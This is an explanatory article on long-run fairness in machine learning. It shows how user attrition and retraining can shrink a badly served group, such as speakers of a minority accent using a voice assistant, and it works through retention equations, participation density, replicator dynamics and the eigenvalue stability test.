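# Long-run fairness in machine learning when users stay or leave according to model performance

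## How model quality and the user population affect each other

Long-run fairness in machine learning concerns how well a model serves different groups of people over many cycles of use and retraining. Most research on fair machine learning uses a fixed dataset to compare a model's errors or decisions across groups at one moment. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls this static fairness. It leaves out how people react to the model. People may stop using a service that works badly for them, and a company that retrains its model on user data then has less data from people like them. The next model may work even worse for that group, including those who stayed.

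### Once around the loop

Suppose a speech recognizer, the software that turns spoken requests into text for a voice assistant, has learned mostly from speakers of one accent and understands a second accent less well. Gaps like this are common. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that, across sixteen systems released between 2021 and 2025, word error rate (roughly, the proportion of words a system gets wrong) differed by an average of 9 to 26 percentage points between a standard accent and the worst-served minority accent.

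Some speakers of the second accent put up with the errors, and others stop using the system. Michel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 English speakers for *It's not a representation of me*. One speaker with an African accent abandoned a voice assistant after repeated failures. Another could set a timer only after switching from an Indian accent to an American one. That speaker still uses the assistant, but that speaker's recordings no longer contain the accent the recognizer needs to be trained on.

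It is harder to establish how many people leave. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites a finding that about 76 percent of people who consider the effort of using voice assistants excessive will never go back to them, but that group may be a small part of all users. The paper's own survey covers 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects, all of whom reported using voice technology regularly, so it excludes anyone who had already quit for good.

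The company now retrains on what its remaining users said. The second accent makes up a smaller share of the data, the new model fits it a little worse, and a few more of its speakers leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, use Amazon's Alexa and Google Home to illustrate how the training data become more skewed if the difference in quality drives non-native speakers away. This is a hypothetical example, not an observation of either product. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that a company may also have trouble noticing the problem because its new data come only from the people who stayed.

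### The loop as an equation

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) stated the problem mathematically in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*.

A *group* is a set of users whose data follow their own distribution, such as the speakers of one dialect. Each request produces a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a misunderstood request and 0 for a correct one. The *risk* of group k, written R_k, is the average loss for its users. A *round* is one cycle in which the company deploys a model, users react, and the company retrains. The *active users* are the people who use the system in a given round, and the next training run uses only their data.

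Between rounds, some active users stay and some new ones join. The *retention rate* ν(R_k) is the fraction of group k's active users who remain, and it falls as their risk rises. *Arrivals*, b_k, are the new users who join in each round whatever the model does. The expected number of active users in the group, its *user count* N_k, therefore follows

$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\nu(R_k) + b_k .$$

The user population in turn affects the model through training. *Average-loss training* (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) chooses the model with the lowest average loss over active users. Let s_k be group k's *share*, its fraction of all active users. With plenty of data, average-loss training amounts to minimizing the sum of s_k R_k over the groups, so a group's share is its weight in the choice of model.

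Suppose a change to the recognizer would lower group A's error rate by 1 percentage point and raise group B's by 50. Average-loss training would not make this change if B made up 10 percent of active users, because the average error would rise by 4.1 points, but it would if B made up only 1 percent, because the average would then fall by 0.49 points.

With unlimited data, the groups' shares of the user population matter only if no single model can suit both accents perfectly. In practice, a small group also suffers because the model has fewer examples of it to learn from. Hashimoto and colleagues assume unlimited data in their stability analysis, so the instability they find comes only from how much weight each group gets in training.

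### Count, share and density

A group can shrink in its number of users, its share of the user population, or its *participation density*, d_k, which is the fraction of all prospective users in group k who are active. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2023) bases its account of fairness on participation density.

Suppose group A has 200,000 prospective users and group B has 20,000. Each group starts with 2,000 active users and gains 1,000 more per round. The recognizer makes no errors on A's requests but gets half of B's wrong, and the share of each group's active users who leave each round equals its error rate. Group A therefore grows by 1,000 users per round, while B loses as many users as it gains and stays at 2,000. The last two rows of the table show separate cases for comparison.

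| | Active users, A | Active users, B | Share of B | Density of A | Density of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| Round 16 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Round 196 | 198,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Both groups lose nine tenths of their round-16 users | 1,800 | 200 | 10% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Everyone takes part | 200,000 | 20,000 | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |

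B's count stays constant while its share drops from half to one percent. If A could grow without limit, B's share would go to zero even though 2,000 people in B would still be using the system and getting errors on half their requests. Under the equation for N_k, a group's count can never fall below its arrivals b_k, so no group can become empty. In papers that use this equation, a vanishing group is one whose share goes to zero.

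Meanwhile, the company's headline figure, the average error over all active users, falls from 25 percent in round 0 to 5 percent in round 16 and 0.5 percent in round 196, although nothing has improved for anyone. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that overall accuracy can rise while a badly served minority shrinks, because the minority counts for less in the average.

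Share can also be misleading. B's share is 10 percent both in round 16 and after both groups have collapsed, so a rule that required only constant shares would not detect the collapse. Density reveals it, which is why Chen and colleagues define *asymptotically fair participation* as every group's density tending to 1. A small share is also not evidence of exclusion, since B's share is only 9.1 percent in the last row, where every prospective user takes part.

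The drawback of density is that measuring it requires knowing the number of prospective users, which usage data alone do not include. Even each group's share of users can be impossible to calculate. Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, assume that the company does not know which group each user belongs to.

### Steady states and the way to them

A *steady state*, or fixed point, is a population and model that stay the same from round to round. The simplest case has one group and a constant retention rate. If 80 percent of users stay each round and 100 new ones arrive, the steady state is 500 users, because 500 × 0.8 + 100 = 500. Starting from 1,000 users, the count falls to 900, then 820, then 756. Its distance from 500 shrinks by a fifth each round, so the count is about 506 after 20 rounds. This steady state is *stable*, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

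The *transient phase* is all the rounds before the system gets close to its steady state. Its length can differ greatly between systems with the same steady state. With 98 percent retention and 10 arrivals per round, the steady state is again 500 users, but a population that starts at 1,000 still has about 834 users after 20 rounds and takes about 220 rounds to fall to 506.

Not every steady state is stable. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give a toy example in which every data point from group A equals 1, every data point from group B equals 0, and the model is a single number that should be close to both. With squared error as the loss, average-loss training picks a number equal to A's share, s. A's risk is then (1 − s)² and B's is s². Each round, A's share grows by a tenth of the difference between B's risk and A's,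 which works out as

$$s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.1\,\bigl(2s(t) - 1\bigr).$$

An even split, s = 0.5, is a steady state because the second term is zero there, but any distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. If A starts with a share of 0.7, its share rises to 0.74, 0.79, 0.85, 0.91 and almost 1 over the next five rounds, and B is gone one round later. B can disappear completely because this rule moves the shares directly and has no arrivals. The even split treats both groups alike, but no real system would stay there, because even the slightest imbalance grows.

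A disturbance dies out when the multiplier is below 1, as in the example with 0.8, and grows when it is above 1, as in the example with 1.2. With several groups, the same threshold applies to the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the update's matrix of derivatives. Hashimoto and colleagues used this test to prove that average-loss training can make an equal split unstable.

### Loops that change people instead of the mix of people

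Feedback between models and people takes other forms too, and results about one form may not apply to another. Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the process that a model's decision affects.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system at all | Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant |
| Individual | People's actual characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
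| Feature | The measurements that the model takes as input | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from applicants it accepted |
| Outcome | The result that the model was predicting | A high interest rate, charged because of a predicted default, makes default more likely |

The speech recognizer is an example of the sampling loop. The ML model loop is similar because it also leaves some people under-represented in the data. However, a rejected loan applicant may well apply again, while a speaker who has quit sends no more requests. Several loops can also run at once. For example, a lender's decisions may change credit scores and discourage some people from applying.

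Much of the literature on long-run fairness studies feedback loops that change people. In the lending model of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Nobody joins or leaves, so the natural measure of harm is a falling average score. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), a recent paper in the same line of work, finds conditions under which a lender that gives more weight to fairness also has lower losses once applicants return with scores altered by earlier decisions. That result depends on how acceptance and rejection change people's qualifications, so it gives no reason to expect the same of a voice assistant, where users don't change but some of them leave.

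Jin and colleagues compare the two kinds of loop. Their second toy example fixes the group shares at 0.7 and 0.3 and lets people adjust their own features to get a favourable decision, which people in group A can do much more than people in group B. Retraining raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.625 in response, and the model ends up perfectly accurate for A and 88 percent accurate for B. Both groups are still fully present, so the model's errors on B remain visible in the data, whereas in the sampling loop much of the evidence of bad service is lost when users leave.

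The two kinds are harder to separate than the equations suggest. Pagan and colleagues simulated a sampling loop on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users, 496 in group 1 and 504 in group 2, where group 2 was less interested on average in the one item on offer. Users who were not recommended the item left, and the larger a group was at that point, the more likely it was to supply the replacement. Group 2 had shrunk to 89 members after 10,000 time steps and stayed at that size. The users who remained in both groups were the most interested ones, so their data misrepresented each group as a whole. Hashimoto and colleagues' equations exclude this effect because they hold each group's data distribution fixed and let only the mix of groups change.

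This setup raises three questions. The first is when the loop makes a small imbalance grow or die out, and which groups are left at the end. The second is what would count as fair, since constant shares, equal risks and full participation are different demands. The third is what happens to users before the system settles, which may take 20 rounds or 220.

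## Rules for when users stay, leave and return

Researchers have mostly assumed how bad service affects whether users stay, leave or return. Their assumptions differ and have little survey data behind them. For nearly every rule, the examples below use the same two groups. The model gets 10 percent of group A's requests wrong and 20 percent of group B's. It is not retrained, so any change in the groups comes from the users' behaviour alone.

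### Retention plus arrivals

Setting departures equal to arrivals in the retention equation, N_k(1 − ν(R_k)) = b_k, gives group k's steady state:

$$N_k^* = \frac{b_k}{1-\nu(R_k)} .$$

Hashimoto and colleagues give ν(R_k) = 1 − R_k as an example of a retention function. With this function, A keeps 90 percent of its users each round and B keeps 80 percent. If 1,000 people join each group per round, A settles at 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 users and B at 1,000/0.2 = 5,000.

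B ends up half the size of A because its users leave at twice the rate. Retention rates of 0.99 and 0.98 would also give a ratio of two to one, even though they are only one percentage point apart, while 0.5 and 0.4 would give just 1.2 to one. Small differences in quality therefore matter most for a service that keeps nearly all of its users. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for two groups whose retention rates converge:

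$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} \to \frac{b_A}{b_B}\cdot\frac{1-\nu_B}{1-\nu_A} .$$

The gap between A and B takes many rounds to reach its full size. If both groups start with 1,000 users, B's share falls to 44 percent after 5 rounds, 40 percent after 10, and eventually 33 percent. It keeps falling after round 10 because A continues to grow for much longer, while B is already close to its final size.

Constant arrivals keep B from vanishing. Even if every B user quit after one round, the 1,000 newcomers would still make up 9 percent of all users. This protection depends entirely on the assumption that the model doesn't affect arrivals. Zhang and colleagues also consider a more general rule in which it does. If B's bad reputation cut its arrivals to 500 per round, B would settle at 2,500 users, and if nobody joined at all, it would disappear.

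Hashimoto and colleagues assume that errors drive people away, and that every group has the same retention function. Neither has to be true. Chen and colleagues suggest that younger users may forgive occasional glitches that would make older users give up, in which case equal error rates would not produce equal retention. Zhang and colleagues let the cause of departure vary with the application:

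- **Errors.** This suits speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where people want the right output.
- **Rejections.** A loan or job applicant may leave after being turned down, even if the decision was correct. A perfectly accurate model that rejects 30 percent of one group and 60 percent of another would then produce the same two-to-one ratio as above.
- **Unequal treatment within a group.** People may expect qualified applicants to do better than unqualified ones. Zhang and colleagues measure this as the fraction of the group that is both qualified and accepted, minus the fraction that is unqualified but accepted.

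The last measure equals the fraction of qualified people minus the error rate. Within one group, it falls by as much as the error rate rises, but it can differ between groups with the same error rate. If 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of another are qualified and both have 10 percent errors, the measure is 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second group loses more people.

### Individuals who leave and come back

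The retention equation depends only on a group's average risk, not on which members get the errors. Chen and colleagues instead model each person in a fixed population of prospective users. An active user always stays if the model handles their request correctly, and stays with a small probability, q, if it makes an error. An absent person returns with a small probability, r, regardless of the model.

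Take someone whom the model misclassifies every time, such as a speaker whose accent it never understands. If p is the probability that this person is active, then in the next round

$$p(t+1) = q\,p(t) + r\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr).$$

Setting p(t+1) equal to p(t) gives the long-run value

$$p^* = \frac{r}{1-q+r} .$$

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.05, this is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The person tries the service now and then, gets an error and usually leaves again. Someone whom the model always gets right will eventually return and then never leave. If the model permanently misclassifies 20 percent of group B, B's participation density settles at

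$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.053 \approx 0.81 .$$

So B's density never reaches 1, the level that asymptotically fair participation requires. An audit of active users would find an error rate of only about 1.3 percent.

The result is very different if the same errors fall on people at random. Each B user then faces a 20 percent chance of an error every round and stays with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Density settles at 0.05/(0.18 + 0.05), or about 0.22. The error rate across all of B's prospective users is 20 percent in both cases, but concentrated errors drive away a fifth of the group almost completely, while with random errors nearly everyone leaves at some point. Which case is more realistic depends on the product. Errors caused by an accent affect the same users every day, while errors caused by background noise vary with the user's surroundings.

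People also leave much faster than they come back. Suppose group B starts with a density of 0.4, as the minority group does in Chen and colleagues' simulations, and the model permanently misclassifies a fifth of the group. Density drops to 0.36 after one round because most of the misclassified users quit. Density takes about three rounds to get back to 0.40, and reaches only 0.52 after ten rounds and 0.77 after fifty.

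A group cannot vanish under this rule as long as r is above zero. If r is zero, departures are permanent, and random errors would empty group B, with only 2 percent of its initial users left after 20 rounds. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies permanent departure. In its model, a user who doesn't click on a recommendation may leave for good, but a new user then arrives, so the system never runs out of people.

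The users who stay are a biased sample, as in Pagan and colleagues' simulation, and a recommender can use that. One of Ben-Porat and colleagues' examples has two types of user and two categories of article, and anyone who doesn't click leaves immediately. The best strategy recommends one category until the seventh recommendation and then switches to the other, because each click makes it slightly more likely that the user is of the type that prefers the other category. In that example, switching gains only about 0.00001 clicks per user over never switching.

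### Leaving only after several errors

Few people abandon a product after one mistake, so Chen and colleagues simulate a second rule, under which a user may leave after, say, three errors. They describe the errors as both consecutive and accumulated, which are very different conditions. The table gives the average number of rounds until a user meets each condition, assuming independent errors.

| Condition for leaving | Group A, 10% errors | Group B, 20% errors | Ratio |
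|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Three errors in total | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| Three errors in a row | 1,110 | 155 | 7.2 |

If users count every error, patience delays departures but doesn't change the ratio between how long the two groups stay. If a correct response resets the count, users in both groups stay far longer, but the difference between them widens. For users who leave after three errors in a row, for example, doubling the error rate makes such a run about eight times as likely. Patience does little for a user for whom the model is always wrong, who reaches three errors in three rounds under either rule.

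Chen and colleagues' simulations are consistent with the idea that change is slower when users are more patient. They ran both rules on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, with men and women as the groups and a starting minority density of 0.4. Average-loss training reduced that density to 0.29 when one error could drive a user away, and to 0.36 when it took three. Improvement was also slower with patient users. On artificial data, their own method, which plans several rounds ahead, raised the minority density from 0.4 to 0.92 under the one-error rule but only to 0.47 under the three-error rule. The simulations were of limited length, so the final densities partly reflect the speed of change.

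### Participation as an immediate response

Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, leave out memory altogether. The number of prospective users in each group is fixed, and participation density depends only on the group's current loss:

$$d_k = f_k(R_k),$$

where f_k is a decreasing function that can differ between groups. Nobody has to be won back. If a group has dropped to almost nothing and the next model serves it well, its members all return at once.

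The shape of f_k matters because, where the curve is steep, a fairly modest change in the model can make a group almost disappear. In Raab and colleagues' illustration, losses run from −1 (best) to 0 (worst), and density follows a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp[20(R_k + 0.62)]). The best available models trade one group's loss against the other's along a quarter circle. A model that treats both groups equally gives each a loss of −0.71 and a density of 85 percent. Moving along the circle to a loss of −0.9 for group 1 raises that group's density to almost 100 percent, but group 2's loss rises to −0.44 and its density falls to about 2 percent.

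Like the previous rules, the stay-or-return rule leads to a density that depends only on risk, r/(1 − ν(R_k) + r), if errors are random and the model is fixed. Raab and colleagues' rule is therefore a reasonable approximation if the density has plenty of time to settle between one model and the next, but a poor one if, for example, the company retrains every week and disappointed users take a year to try again.

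### Growth by imitation or word of mouth

In the rules so far, the number of newcomers doesn't depend on how many people in the group already use the service. If people join because their friends recommend it, a large group attracts more newcomers than a small one. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) model this in *Evolutionary Prediction Games* with a family of rules from evolutionary biology. Accuracy takes the place of biological fitness, so a group's share of users generally rises if the model's accuracy for that group is above the average over all users and falls if it is below.

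Their simulations use replicator dynamics, a standard rule of this type. In its usual round-by-round form, each group's share changes in proportion to its accuracy, a_k, relative to the average, ā:

$$s_k(t+1) = s_k(t)\,\frac{a_k}{\bar a} .$$

With accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, the ratio of A's share to B's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 each round. Starting from an even split, B's share falls to 24 percent after 10 rounds, 9 percent after 20 and under 1 percent after 40. With the same accuracies, the retention equation gave B a third of all users. The difference is due entirely to arrivals, because the retention equation produces the same shares as replicator dynamics when b_k is zero.

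Saig and Rosenfeld acknowledge that they exclude outside forces that could prevent extinction, and that their extinction results describe the limit and don't show how long extinction takes. Under replicator dynamics, a group that has completely disappeared cannot return, however good the model becomes, because nobody in the group is left to recommend the model.

A group can also disappear when new users join through word of mouth, even if users don't compare groups. Chen and colleagues assume in their simulations that a higher density attracts more new users. Suppose, for illustration, that an absent person's chance of joining is 0.15 times the group's density, and that errors fall at random with q = 0.1 as before. Group A loses 9 percent of its active users per round and settles at a density of 0.4. Group B loses 18 percent, but recommendations can replace at most 15 percent, so its density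 goes to zero.

People may also compare a service with its competitors, as in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022). Each group has a fixed size and divides its members, or their time, between several services. In the paper's main example, the share of group k using service j is multiplied each round by exp(−γR_kj), where R_kj is the group's risk on that service and γ sets how quickly people react. The shares are then rescaled to sum to one. Using no service can be treated as another option with a constant risk.

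B's participation then depends on whether the service beats B's alternative, however well the service works for A. If doing without the service is as bad as a 30 percent error rate, both groups end up participating fully. If it is only as bad as a 15 percent error rate, all of A joins and all of B leaves. Dean and colleagues also allow for people who can't or won't switch, such as a group that always keeps 20 percent of its activity with one service.

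### The same error rates under each rule

The table compares long-run results for group A, which has a 10 percent error rate, and group B, which has a 20 percent error rate. The two groups have either equal arrivals or equal numbers of prospective users. Where absent people return independently, each returns with probability 0.05. Under the three-error rule, users always leave at their third error, and their error count restarts at zero when they return.

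| Rule | What is fixed | What drives departure | Can a group vanish? | B's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention plus arrivals | Arrivals per round | Errors, rejections or unequal treatment | No, while people keep arriving | 33% |
| Stay or return, same people always misclassified | Prospective users | A person's own errors | No, if people return | 47% |
| Stay or return, random errors | Prospective users | A person's own errors | No, if people return | 38% |
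| Three errors in total | Prospective users | A person's accumulated errors | No, if people return | 42% |
| Immediate response | Prospective users | The group's current loss | Almost, but it can return at once | Below 50%, depending on the curve |
| Imitation between groups | Sum of the shares | Worse accuracy than average | Yes, permanently | 0% |
| Choice between services | Size of each group | Worse service than the alternative | Yes, if the alternative is better | 50% or 0% |

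All of these rules normally keep each group's data distribution fixed, as Jin and colleagues point out about most earlier work on retention. Even so, the same two error rates leave group B with anywhere from half of all users to none, depending on the rule. A theorem about extinction that relies on imitation therefore doesn't apply to a voice assistant preinstalled on every new phone, because people from both groups keep arriving whatever their friends think of it.

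The rule also determines what a company would need to equalize. Equal error rates keep the groups in proportion to their arrivals if errors drive people away equally in both groups, but generally not if rejections do. Similarly, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that the best definition of fairness in recommendation depends on how users and creators behave, even when the system's goals are the same.

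The rules also differ in how long a temporary mistake reduces participation. Suppose everyone in group B is active, one faulty update misclassifies all of them for a single round, and every later model is perfect. If participation responds immediately, B returns to full participation one round later. Under the stay-or-return rule with q = 0.1 and r = 0.05, B's density drops to 0.1 and takes 43 rounds to get back to 0.9. With the same q but permanent departures and no new arrivals, B's density stays at 0.1.

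## How retraining turns a small imbalance into a large one

Under the retention equation, a group served by a fixed model approaches the same size regardless of how many users it starts with, as long as some users leave each round. Retraining can change this because a small lead in users for one group makes the next model favour that group, and the lead can then grow. Hashimoto and colleagues call this growth *disparity amplification* and prove that, under average-loss training, it can start from a fair state in which all groups have the same number of users and the same risk.

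### The eigenvalue test

Suppose the system is in a steady state and a few extra A users turn up. Some of them will still be there next round. They also raise A's share, which moves the retrained model towards A. That changes every group's risk, and therefore how many users each group keeps. The *Jacobian* of the population update, J, collects all these effects in one matrix. Its entry in row j and column k is the number of extra group j users next round per extra group k user now. Hashimoto and colleagues show that

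$$J = \operatorname{diag}\bigl(\nu(R_k)\bigr) + \operatorname{diag}\bigl(N_k\,|\nu'(R_k)|\bigr)\; G H^{-1} G^{\top}\, C .$$

The first term covers the users who simply stay. The second covers the detour through the model, and it is easiest to read from right to left:

- C converts changes in user counts into changes in shares.
- H is the curvature of the average loss around its minimum. If the minimum lies in a flat valley (small H), a small change in the shares moves the best model a long way.
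- G contains the slope of each group's risk, meaning how fast it changes as the model moves.
- |ν′(R_k)| is the extra fraction of group k's users who leave per unit of extra risk.

The steady state is unstable if the largest eigenvalue of J is above 1 in absolute value, and stable if it is below 1.

The test becomes much simpler when all K groups have the same size and the same risk R. A small imbalance then grows or shrinks each round by a factor of at most

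$$\nu(R) + |\nu'(R)|\,\frac{\rho}{K},$$

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of GH⁻¹Gᵀ. The factor is above 1, and the fair state unstable, when

$$\rho > \frac{K\,\bigl(1-\nu(R)\bigr)}{|\nu'(R)|} .$$

The left side measures how much one group's gain hurts the others. If the same model is best for everyone, all the slopes are zero, so ρ is zero and any imbalance dies out. The right side measures how strongly the population resists imbalance. Each round, a fraction 1 − ν(R) of users leaves and equal numbers of newcomers from each group replace them, which pulls the shares back towards an even split. The more strongly users react to a change in risk, the weaker this pull is by comparison.

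With the retention function ν(R) = 1 − R, the condition becomes ρ > KR. So for the same strength of conflict between the groups, a fair state with low risk is easier to upset than one with high risk. When risk is low, few users leave, so newcomers make up only a small share of users and do little to restore the balance.

### Estimating a mean

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the test with an example similar to Jin and colleagues' first toy example. The model is again a single number, θ, with squared error as the loss, but the data points equal +1 in group A and −1 in group B. Retention is ν(R) = exp(−R), and both groups have the same arrivals.

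Average-loss training sets θ to the mean of the data, which equals A's share minus B's. At an even split, θ is 0 and both groups have a risk of 1. The slopes of the two risks at θ = 0 are −2 and 2, and the curvature H is 2, so

$$G H^{-1} G^{\top} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho = 4 .$$

The paper gives H as 1/2, but that is its inverse. On the other side, ν(1) and |ν′(1)| both equal 1/e, so the threshold is 2(1 − 1/e)e = 2(e − 1), or about 3.44. Since 4 exceeds this threshold, the fair state is unstable.

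It is easy to check this without any matrices. Let A have a fraction m more users than its steady-state number and B a fraction m fewer, so that the shares differ by m and θ = m. A's risk is then (1 − m)², or roughly 1 − 2m, and its retention rate is about (1 + 2m)/e. Multiplying by the number of A users gives

$$\frac{N^*(1+m)(1+2m)}{e} \approx \frac{N^*(1+3m)}{e}.$$

After the newcomers arrive, A is ahead by a fraction 3m/e, so the gap grows by a factor of 3/e ≈ 1.10 per round. One of the three m's comes from the users A already had, and the other two come from better retention.

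The table follows the full equations, without this approximation, for 1,000 arrivals per group and an initial gap of one percentage point.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Share of B | Risk of A | Risk of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,598 | 1,566 | 49.5% | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1,706 | 1,479 | 46.4% | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| 31 | 2,016 | 1,329 | 39.7% | 0.63 | 1.45 | 0.96 |
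| 40 | 2,948 | 1,165 | 28.3% | 0.32 | 2.06 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 6,161 | 1,063 | 14.7% | 0.09 | 2.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | about 46,000 | 1,022 | 2% | 0.00 | 3.83 | 0.08 |

The gap passes 20 percentage points in round 31. The process then speeds up because A's users have almost no reason to leave and A grows by nearly 1,000 users per round, which pushes B's share towards zero. The average loss falls by more than 90 percent while B's risk nearly quadruples. Creager and colleagues' warning about overall accuracy matters more here than in the earlier fixed-model example, because B's service is now getting worse.

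This can happen even if nobody favours A, because chance alone creates an initial imbalance. With about 3,200 users, the two shares in the training data typically differ by nearly 2 percentage points. With a million users, the typical difference is only 0.1 points, but if it grows by 10 percent per round, it still reaches 20 points, only later, at about round 54.

### Why a median is worse

If we use the absolute distance between θ and the data point instead of the squared loss, the best model is the median of the data. When the groups are equal in size, every θ from −1 to 1 minimizes the average loss, including θ = 0. A single extra user in group A makes θ = +1 the only solution.

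A's risk drops from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 2. If A has 1,583 users and B has 1,582, all of A's users stay for the next round and only 14 percent of B's do. B's share falls to 32 percent after one round and 15 percent after five. With the mean, B's share took 50 rounds to fall that low, even though the initial gap was much larger.

The average loss has no curvature between the two groups, so nothing limits how far the model moves when their shares change. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that no retention function could make the fair state stable. Loyal users can slow the process, but the model still jumps to fit whichever group is larger.

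The exact jump depends on having only two groups with no variation within them. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a smoother case, with three groups scattered around the corners of a triangle and a model that minimizes the average distance to the data. Placing the model at the centre of the triangle treats all three groups equally, but this was again an unstable steady state under average-loss training. Arrivals were only 50 per group in a population of 1,000, so newcomers did little to keep the groups balanced.

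### A classifier that starts out fair

In the best-known demonstration, a simulated classification task, Hashimoto and colleagues placed two clusters of points side by side, one for each group, and trained a logistic regression model to separate two classes with a straight line. A horizontal line is accurate for both groups. The ideal line for each group tilts in a different direction, and is slightly more accurate for that group but no better than a coin toss for the other.

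Each group started with 1,000 users. Every round, it gained 1,000 more and lost a fraction equal to the model's error rate on that group. At first the model was about equally accurate for both groups. Random differences then left the right-hand cluster with slightly less data, and the line began to tilt towards the left-hand cluster. By round 500, the right-hand cluster had almost no data.

"Almost no data" means a very small share of the total data. In the earlier example with 1,000 arrivals and a 50 percent error rate, the shrinking group would still have about 2,000 users, but they would make up only 0.4 percent of all users if the other group had never lost anyone.

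In most of the simulation's ten runs, the smaller group's accuracy collapsed only after about round 300, so an audit in round 200 would probably have found a fair and accurate model. In the mean example, the gap similarly grew from only 7 percentage points in round 20 to 71 points in round 50.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, reran the experiment with the original code and parameters and again found that average-loss training let one group's share and accuracy collapse. Because the groups started out equal, the researchers had to define the "minority" afterward as the group with the smaller average share over the whole run, so in some rounds the "minority" was the larger group.

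They then adjusted each model's predictions to give both groups equal rates of true and false positives. This prevented the collapse, even when the group labels used for the adjustment were wrong 45 percent of the time. This result fits the retention equation, under which equal risks keep the groups in proportion to their arrivals. Worst-case training also prevents the collapse.

### What keeps an even split stable

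In the mean example, 4 is not far above 3.44, so fairly small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Suppose data within each group vary around +1 or −1 with a variance of 0.1. This adds 0.1 to everyone's risk, whatever the model. The growth factor becomes 3/exp(1.1), or about 0.999, so the even split is barely stable. The extra error protects B only because it drives more people out of both groups each round, so newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, make up more of the population.

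The growth factor depends on how users react to errors. If retention is exp(−cR), where a larger c means less patient users, the growth factor is (1 + 2c)/exp(c), which rises with c until c = 1/2 and then falls.

| c | Retention at an even split | Growth factor of the gap | Rounds for a small gap to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.09 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.21 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.10 | 7.0 |
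| 2 | 14% | 0.68 | never; it shrinks |

The even split is stable only if c is above about 1.26, which means fewer than 29 percent of users stay from one round to the next. Few services could survive losing that many. If users are very patient, the split is still unstable, but the gap grows more slowly.

A company can also make its model less responsive to the data. Adding a penalty of 0.2θ² to the training loss raises the curvature from 2 to 2.4 and lowers ρ to 3.33, below the threshold, so a small gap shrinks by about 2 percent per round. The result is fair because the penalty pulls θ towards 0, which happens to suit both groups equally. A penalty that pulled θ towards +1 would favour A. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore say that extra curvature can at best stabilize average-loss training at a steady state that may itself be unfair.

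Stability also guarantees recovery only from small disturbances. With c = 2, a slight imbalance disappears quickly. But if A has 6,000 users and B has 1,000, A's risk is so low that A keeps growing without limit. If A starts with 4,500 users instead, it shrinks back. A stable fair state therefore does little to help a service whose groups start out very unequal.

Jin and colleagues cite a stricter condition, which guarantees that there is only one steady state for the system to reach:

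$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1 .$$

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model or the previous data changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. For squared loss, β and γ are equal, so ε must be below one half. Near the even split, a change of 0.01 in θ shifts the next round's data by about 0.0074 when c = 1 and 0.0054 when c = 2, so ε is too large in both cases. When c = 2, the fair state is stable but the stricter condition fails, as it should, because retraining from a large imbalance does not lead to the fair state.

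In some feedback loops, retraining shrinks differences instead of amplifying them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies models that influence the outcomes they predict. Suppose the best prediction is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the deployed model and a linear response to that model. If the response has a strength of at most q < 1, the difference between two systems that started with different models shrinks at least as fast as qᵗ over t rounds. Arrivals in the retention equation play a similar role to the first part, because they don't depend on the model either, but in the mean example there are too few of them to outweigh the rest of the loop.

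### How far the analysis reaches

Hashimoto and colleagues' test assumes that the company has unlimited data, retrains fully every round, and uses a smooth loss with a single, clearly curved minimum. Large neural networks generally don't satisfy the last condition, so the test can't show whether a modern speech recognizer is stable. The test also requires the retention function and each group's risk, which a company can't measure directly if it doesn't know which groups its users belong to.

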